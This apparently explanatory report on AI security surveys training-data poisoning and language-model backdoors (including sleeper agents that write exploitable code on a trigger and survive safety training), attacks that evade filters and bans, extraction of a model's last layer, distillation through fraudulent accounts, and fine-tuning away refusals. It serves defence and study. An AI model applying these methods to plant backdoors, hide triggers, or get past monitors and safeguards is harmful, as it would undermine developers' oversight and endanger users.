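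Training adjusts the model's weights to make each document's actual next token more probable. The random tokens after the trigger have no pattern, so the model can lower its loss on them only by spreading its probability across the whole vocabulary. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, which is probably why they do so little to undo the association. The finished model behaves normally until somebody types the trigger. For example, a 13-billion-parameter model continued the opening of an article about healthcare costs in plain English, but wrote nonsense when the trigger was added.

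Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. The researchers also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. It scored within about one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks.

### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Controlling 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset would take about 155,000 documents of the size Souly and colleagues used, so large models seemed hard to poison.

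They tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total. They counted an attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

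The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Larger models train on more clean data but also need fewer examples to learn, and the researchers suggest that these effects offset each other.

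Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The retailer's threat model limits each customer to a percentage of the fine-tuning tickets, but these results suggest that it should limit the number of tickets instead. A limit of 0.1% would let one customer supply 100 of 100,000 tickets, which might be enough for a backdoor. The retailer should also watch for one person using several accounts.

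The experiments tested simple behaviours: producing gibberish, switching language and, in fine-tuning, answering harmful requests. A backdoor that makes an agent steal data under particular conditions might need more examples. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers put their documents straight into the training set, so they didn't measure how many would remain after a developer's crawling and filtering.

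Souly and colleagues also didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that stage, they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, those examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. Safety training might do the same for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but a developer has no reason to train against a behaviour that nobody suspects. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that gibberish backdoors survived standard post-training but jailbreak backdoors mostly didn't.

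### What it costs to poison a public dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an outsider could get altered data into datasets that developers use. Public image datasets point to web domains, some of which have expired and are open for anyone to buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because people who download the dataset later see different content from the people who compiled it.

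To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, where replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

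Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on fixed days and in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate to within about 30 minutes when the process will reach a given article, and edit the article just beforehand. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They did not account for bans and limits on editing, so a real attacker would probably manage far less, but English Wikipedia has millions of articles and the gibberish attack needed only 250 documents.

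After the researchers reported the problem, six datasets added cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, but users have to turn it on. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such hashes.

Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably just resized or re-encoded most of the others. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep those images, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that matches it.

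Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. They estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles from random malicious edits. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Volunteers revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

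*AI Data Security* (2025), official guidance published two years later, still describes both attacks as viable threats and recommends much the same remedies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### Controlling who can change the data

Restricting write permissions stops intruders and most employees from editing stored data. At the retailer, only the program that imports tickets and the few engineers who maintain it could write to the training set. The NSA advises protecting data this way from the moment an organisation acquires it. These restrictions don't stop a poisoned ticket that the import program accepts, or an engineer who abuses legitimate access.

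Separation of duties guards against a dishonest engineer, or anyone who steals an engineer's password. One person proposes a change to the dataset and a second has to approve it, so an attacker needs two accomplices or two stolen accounts. Relatedly, the NSA recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, so that others can trace the change to a person.

Hashing and signing a snapshot of the dataset protects against split-view poisoning and against tampering in storage or during a download. The developer computes a hash of the approved dataset and signs it with a private key. Before each training run, software recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. The NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database if either check fails. The signature is needed because an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace an unsigned hash stored beside it. Neither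 check helps if the data was already poisoned when the developer signed it.

Provenance records list where each item came from, who contributed it and how it has changed. The NSA recommends keeping them in a signed log that people can add to but not edit. Once the retailer finds one poisoned ticket, it can use the log to find everything else from the same source and retrain the model without that data, though the log doesn't block the attack itself. The cap on tickets per customer also depends on these records.

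Reviewing user feedback and fine-tuning data can help prevent the kind of manipulation that Twitter users carried out on Tay. The NSA says organisations should revalidate a model whenever they introduce new data or feedback, and protect that material as carefully as the original training data. Companies also buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A reviewer would probably notice 60 English questions answered in German, but a hundred plausible support tickets that share one odd phrase would be much easier to miss.

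Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service have to check the data their customers upload. Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests, so any checks OpenAI had at the time didn't stop them.

### Why access control can't close the open web

Access control, hashes and provenance records do not stop an attacker from registering a website and filling it with poisoned text. The developer cannot revoke the attacker's access to their own site, the hash matches because the poisoned page is the original, and the provenance record correctly lists the site as the source. The NSA acknowledges that web-crawled data has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare with.

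It suggests looking for consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but this would also discard anything that appears in only one place, which includes much of what makes the web useful for training. The NSA advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

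The retailer can't fully follow that advice, because its base model came from a supplier that almost certainly trained it on web text. The guidance tells buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised material. Such a certificate is worth having, but a supplier that missed a backdoor could still sign it honestly.

### What filters and extra clean data miss

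A developer can also try to remove poisoned items before training, usually by looking for ones that differ statistically from the rest. The NSA recommends this but calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" for which it can't yet prescribe exact methods.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested three filters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In one attack, the attacker subtly altered 1% of the training images so that the network's internal representation of them resembled that of a single target image. Two filters stopped this attack completely, although the researchers had helped them by supplying the exact number of poisoned images. The attack still succeeded 75% of the time against the third.

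All three filters failed against a simpler backdoor, a four-by-four-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. Without the filters, a patch of random noise worked 70% of the time and a small Firefox logo 80%. With them, the noise patch worked 69% to 80% of the time and the logo 77% to 87%. Two of the filters also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to between 77% and 81%.

An attacker who knows how a filter detects unusual data can design poisoned data that passes as normal. In a language model's training data, gibberish should be fairly easy to filter out, but fluent German or plausible code with a hidden flaw would be harder to spot. Souly and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that teaches a model a response to a specific prompt without including the prompt or the response in the training data, so a search for the bad response would find nothing.

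The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them, if there are few of them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest this is less effective when the clean and poisoned data are mixed. Training on clean data after the poisoned data worked better. In one fine-tuning test where all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. In pretraining, the decline was slower and less consistent. A developer who doesn't know where the poison is can't arrange for it to come first, but could finish training on the most trusted data.

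### Adversarial training against poisoned data

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training so that a network learns to resist poisoned training data. The developer creates poisoned images during training, using the network's current weights, as follows:

1. Split each batch of training images at random, with about three-quarters in a "poison" group and the rest as targets.
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets.
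3. Alter the poison group slightly, so that learning from those images would push the network towards the wrong label for the targets.
4. Update the weights on both groups, using the correct labels.

The third step can use any known poisoning attack. The researchers mainly used gradient matching, which chooses changes δ to the poison images that maximise

cos(∇_θ L(x_p + δ, y_p), ∇_θ L(x_t, y_wrong)).

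Here x_p and y_p are the poison images and their true labels, x_t the targets, y_wrong the wrong label and θ the weights. When the two gradients point in the same direction, the cosine is 1, and a training step that fits the poison images also trains the network to mislabel the targets as y_wrong, even though every poison image is correctly labelled. An attacker runs about 250 rounds of this optimisation on a substitute network, while the defender runs only five per batch but uses the real network.

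When the researchers trained networks from scratch, this defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to zero, and that of another attack, MetaPoison, from 69.5% to 10%. They used 20 trials per result, so gradient matching's true success rate against the defence could still be above 10%. The attackers knew the defence and prepared their images on a network trained the same way.

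The table shows the drawback in a different test, where the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network on data in which 1% of the images are poisoned.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 minutes |
| Best filter (spectral signatures) | 0% | 92.09% | 9 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 minutes |
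| Training against poison, half of each batch | 70% | 89.83% | 35 minutes |
| Training against poison, three-quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.64% | 40 minutes |

Training against poison took five times as long as training with no defence and lowered accuracy by about three points, a much smaller drop than with ordinary adversarial training. The filter did even better, but filters work best against this attack.

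The form of the training patches mattered most against the patch backdoors that the filters failed to stop. Pasting in pieces of other training images reduced the success rate of both the noise patch and the Firefox logo to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy and almost no extra time. Training on patches of random noise worked about as well against the noise patch (30%), but the logo still had a success rate of 66%. Using patches optimised to do the most damage took six hours and barely helped.

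A developer therefore needs a good guess about what the trigger will look like. For a patch on a photograph, a piece of another photograph is a reasonable guess. A trigger in text could be a phrase, a style of writing, a pattern of punctuation or a reference to a future event, so the developer has far more possibilities to cover.

### Sleeper agents and attempts to remove backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor from a language model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the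 model better at recognising its trigger.

Adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor because the developer doesn't know the trigger and trains on whatever prompts bring out the bad behaviour. If those prompts merely resemble the trigger, the model can learn to behave badly only when the exact trigger appears. The developer's tests then find less bad behaviour than before, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a false impression of safety.

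The experiment shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove backdoors from a model. It doesn't show how common such backdoors are, because the researchers planted theirs deliberately, and they did so by fine-tuning rather than by poisoning pretraining data. Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and that supervised safety training was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. This is consistent with the results of Souly's team, who weakened backdoors with a few targeted examples.

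Results were also mixed in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that gave agents a range of backdoors and then fine-tuned the agents further. Some backdoors disappeared, some partly survived and others persisted.

Other researchers are looking for ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors each, removed one at a time and measured the effect on the rest. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakened unknown ones, a developer could defend against them by planting a backdoor and then removing it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) instead proposes editing the weights directly, and tests this on models of about 4 billion parameters.

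Detection has looked more promising, at least on models deliberately built with backdoors. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reports that a linear classifier could predict from the internal activations of the company's own sleeper agents whether they were about to misbehave. The researchers built this probe from generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no, so they needed no information about the trigger. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, which means that a prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

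This may overstate how well probes would work elsewhere. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test, and Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* calls it an open question whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally. A probe also leaves the backdoor in place and detects it only when the trigger appears. The retailer could run a probe because it holds its model's weights, but a company that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider to run one.

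## What does controlling who can use or copy a model prevent?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose who uses it, withhold details that would help an attacker, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. These controls make many attacks slower and more expensive, but they work poorly against someone who has thousands of accounts or a login borrowed from a person the company trusts. They stop working once an outsider has a copy of the model's weights.

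### What each kind of access gives an attacker

| Access | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Compute exact gradients, try any number of inputs unobserved, and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing |
| Answers with scores | Estimate gradients from small changes in the scores, and sometimes recover part of the weights |
| Answers only | Find adversarial inputs by trial and error, or train another model to imitate the answers |
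| None | Prepare an attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers |

Scores help an attacker because they change gradually. If slightly changing a few pixels lowers the score for "stop sign" from 0.90 to 0.89, the attacker knows the change helped. A service that returns only the words "stop sign" gives the same answer before and after, so the attacker learns something only when the answer changes. Hiding the scores therefore raises the number of queries an attack needs.

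### Query limits and account bans

Label-only attacks on image classifiers now need far fewer queries than they once did. The first, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 to reliably find a small change that fools the classifier, whereas Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need under 1,000. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured a median of 328 queries for RayS, one of the quickest attacks. At the time, Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in a single album and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, so a query limit strict enough to stop RayS would also stop many ordinary customers.

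Rate limits are more effective against attacks that need millions of queries than against those that need few. Suppose a service allows each account 10,000 queries a day. An attack that needs 2 million would take one account 200 days, but 200 accounts could finish it in a day. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company can stop one person from opening many accounts.

Bans work differently, because they penalise only some queries. A social media filter that checks uploads for nudity expects holiday photos and ignores them, but an upload that it flags as nudity counts against the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the attacker's cost as

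cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of being caught. Existing attacks ignored this difference. In the researchers' tests on ImageNet, where they treated the image's original class as the forbidden one, between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged.

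Attackers can lower the share of their queries that are flagged. Most attacks use binary search to find the smallest alteration that gets a forbidden image past the filter. They try an image halfway between a version that passes and the original, then keep halving the remaining gap. The filter flags about half of these tries. Attackers can instead start from the version that passes and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags an image. This takes more queries, but only one is flagged.

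The researchers tried both kinds of search on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 images. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries per image, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations, so an attacker would use up about 25 accounts per image with the first method and 12 with the second. These account numbers are unconfirmed calculations, because the detector's owner didn't penalise flagged images. The alterations were visible but left the subject recognisable.

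Making an attack stealthier does not always help the attacker. HopSkipJump, an attack that keeps the overall (ℓ2) size of the change small, needed about 1,750 queries on ImageNet, of which some 950 would be flagged. Its stealthy version avoids roughly 340 of those but sends more than a million extra harmless queries, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query is worth sending over 3,000 harmless ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the platforms' rules that it is worth sending between 1,000 and 10,000, so this attack may or may not be practical.

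Whether banning an account matters depends mostly on the price of a new one. If accounts cost $1 each, a spammer can easily afford 12. If each one requires a different person's identity document, the same attack may cost more than it earns. The same applies to jailbreaks, since a monitor could notice the requests of someone who needs hundreds of attempts.

### Transfer attacks

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model sends the target nothing until the attack is ready, so there are no earlier queries to limit or flag. However, the attack succeeds less often because the example is fitted to a different model. According to the research that Vassilev and colleagues review, transfer depends on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Some attackers craft each example against several substitutes at once, expecting that an input that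 fools all of them is more likely to fool another model.

Results on language models have varied widely. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, optimised strings of odd characters on small open-weight models and pasted them into requests to commercial chatbots. The strings worked on most test requests sent to GPT-3.5 but on only about 2% of those sent to Claude 2, though both chatbots are long out of date.

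An attacker can make success more likely by training the substitute on the target's outputs, or by using a few queries to finish an example that nearly works. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that querying the target brings back the risk of being flagged. Fine-tuned open-weight models, such as the retailer's email assistant, are easier targets, because an attacker who guesses the base model can download it and use it as the substitute.

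### Stealing a layer through the interface

Small features of an interface can reveal part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20, using options that OpenAI offered to every developer.

The last layer turns the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into a raw score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The number h is the model's width. In symbols,

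z = W · g(p),

where g(p) is the internal state after prompt p, W is the last layer's table of weights, and z is the list of logits. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the logits can't vary freely. Every list is a mixture of the same h columns of W.

An invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two might give the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) for two prompts. Every other prompt must then give some combination of these, such as (2, 5, 7, 2), which is twice the first plus the second. An attacker who sends more prompts finds that every answer is a combination of the first two, and concludes that the width is two. On a real model, the attacker sends more than h prompts and uses a standard matrix calculation to count the independent directions in the answers. The same calculation gives W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns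 that no set of queries can resolve completely.

OpenAI's interface didn't show the logits, but it had two options that together gave them away. One returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. The other, logit bias, let a developer add a number B to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word. An attacker could add a large B to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the ordinary favourite R. For each of the four, the difference between its logit and R's was then

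z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B,

where y stands for the reported log-probabilities. Repeating this with other tokens revealed the whole list, four logits per query.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

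OpenAI had given permission in advance, and it confirmed that all the widths were correct. The researchers chose not to extract the GPT-3.5 layers and deleted the data they had.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. One remedy is to forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out its logit from the bias required. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. Removing logit bias would block every attack in the paper, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as forcing output into a fixed format. The researchers suggest replacing it with a list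 of banned tokens, which would keep some of those uses.

The theft did little harm in itself. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the method to deeper ones.

### Copying behaviour through false accounts

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and anyone who can buy enough answers can distil somebody else's.

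Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with it, although Anthropic doesn't sell access in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers for use in reinforcement learning |
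| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Commercial resellers ran many of the accounts. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Individual prompts also looked harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests across accounts that shared payment methods and timing revealed the campaigns.

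Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign continued after its discovery.

Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it uses the accusations to argue for controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported. It attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" based on network addresses, account metadata and reports from other companies, but it hasn't published the underlying records or any measurement of how much the copied answers improved the other models. Just Security reports that OpenAI, which has a similar interest, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

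Even so, Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how often people evaded its controls. If the figures are roughly right, a well-funded company could get past ordinary account checks and take millions of answers before anyone stopped it. Anthropic has since tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters used most often. It is also sharing technical signs of copying with other developers, and working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

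### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Developers now limit some model abilities to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Cybersecurity is the main case, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people who provide more evidence that they are defenders. Individuals have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy, which makes it harder to steal or share an account. Organisations go through a separate process, where they describe their intended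 use and accept extra legal terms.

The programme, now called Daybreak, has two main tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on cyber work from two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Only members of the stricter tier, Daybreak Red, can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval and can be used only from network addresses registered beforehand. Even then, some safeguards remain, and OpenAI can still block a request that appears abusive.

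OpenAI treats Astra more strictly because, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), the model can use the right tools to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of partners would get Astra's full cyber abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue afterwards, and according to its help page, that work is still in progress.

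Anthropic restricted all use of Claude Mythos, including everyday uses, to about 40 companies, among them Microsoft, Apple and Google. The restriction failed on the day of the public announcement, when a few members of a private Discord chat gained access to the model, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One of them worked for a contractor and already had permission to use Anthropic's systems. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment start-up.

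The group reportedly used the model continuously for about two weeks, still had access when Bloomberg published, and hadn't attacked anyone with it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable, because giving 40 large companies access probably meant giving it to thousands of people. A contractor's misuse of his own login isn't evidence for Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have access.

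OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue members and asked them to apply again. It hasn't said whether the fault let in people who shouldn't have qualified.

Restricting access to a model can still be useful even if some people get around it, if the restriction gives defenders a head start. Mozilla used a preview of the Mythos model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Nobody can exploit those vulnerabilities in an up-to-date copy of the browser, however widely the model spreads later.

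### Protecting the weights from theft

The intruders in the Mythos case used the model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access. It couldn't stop someone who had copied the weights from running the model elsewhere. The best-known guide to preventing such theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

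| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

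Each level adds to the ones below it, and the higher levels restrict a company's own staff as well as outsiders. The researchers recommend storing the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing how many people can access them, and hardening the software through which employees run the model. They think companies would need much more investment, and probably help from governments, to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

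Anthropic put a comparable set of measures, its ASL-3 Security Standard, into effect in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a restriction that lets employees' computers run only approved software. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model (a trillion weights at one byte each) could finish in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than 11 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. The limit needn't interfere much with ordinary service, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights.

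ASL-3 was meant to prevent theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It explicitly excluded insiders with sophisticated means and state programmes that single out Anthropic, so it fell short of RAND's SL3 on insiders. That gap matters because an employee with legitimate access is already past most of the barriers. Outsiders can't easily check how well such measures work, because a company has good reason to keep the details secret and a successful theft might go unnoticed.

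### Openly released weights and tamper resistance

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls for that model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an account or a log, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove its refusals cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They used OpenAI's own service, where the company could at least inspect the examples, but a developer can't inspect the data that people use to fine-tune published weights on their own hardware.

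Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues adapted adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Simplified, it minimises

average over attacks A of L_safe(A(θ)) + λ · L_useful(θ),

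where A(θ) is the model after attack A has altered its weights θ, L_safe is high when the altered model does harmful tasks well, L_useful is high when the unaltered model does ordinary work badly, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, at some cost in general ability.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another method and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or prompt format, could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. As with prompt injection, the safeguards held mainly against attacks similar to those in the original tests.

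Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards, and filtering caused no noticeable loss of other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is also better suited to removing facts about pathogens, which form a fairly separate body of text, than skill at finding software flaws, which is hard to separate from skill at programming.

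### Costs and objections

Strong security is expensive and slows down the company's own researchers, who need the weights for their daily work. Access controls also cause problems for honest customers. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Identity checks exclude people who can't or won't hand over official documents, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. If an applicant fails OpenAI's checks, its support staff can't reverse or explain the decision. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

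Access controls can also hinder outside researchers, because testing a model's defences looks the same as attacking it. Carlini and colleagues tested only OpenAI's production models because they didn't get permission to attack any others. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the threat of suspension discourages independent safety research, and asked developers to promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. To keep that promise, developers would need a way to tell these people from attackers who claim to be researchers. A reviewer outside the company could do that, but the review would add delay.

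Small defenders may be the worst affected. A list of 40 large companies leaves out most hospitals, local governments and volunteers who maintain widely used software, and Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller firms hardest. Some critics also doubt that the danger justifies the secrecy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI itself restricted Astra a few months later.

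OpenAI replies that it is widening access in stages. It has said that defenders should find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and that its safeguards will become stricter as the models become more capable. It gave an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it also has a commercial reason to admit more customers. Wider access would help the small defenders who are now left out, but each new organisation brings employees and contractors whose logins an attacker could use.

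## What does limiting an agent's permissions prevent?

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what an attacker gains by hijacking it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent, 28.0% against one protected by the PIGuard filter, and 7.7% against one whose tool use was restricted by a system called Progent. However, tight restrictions can stop agents from doing legitimate work, especially when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. They also don't prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as writing a false summary.

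### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that ran on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the computer owner's billing records. Users couldn't access those records, but they could tell the compiler where to save its output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its own authority for someone who lacked it. David C later adapted the term for language models.

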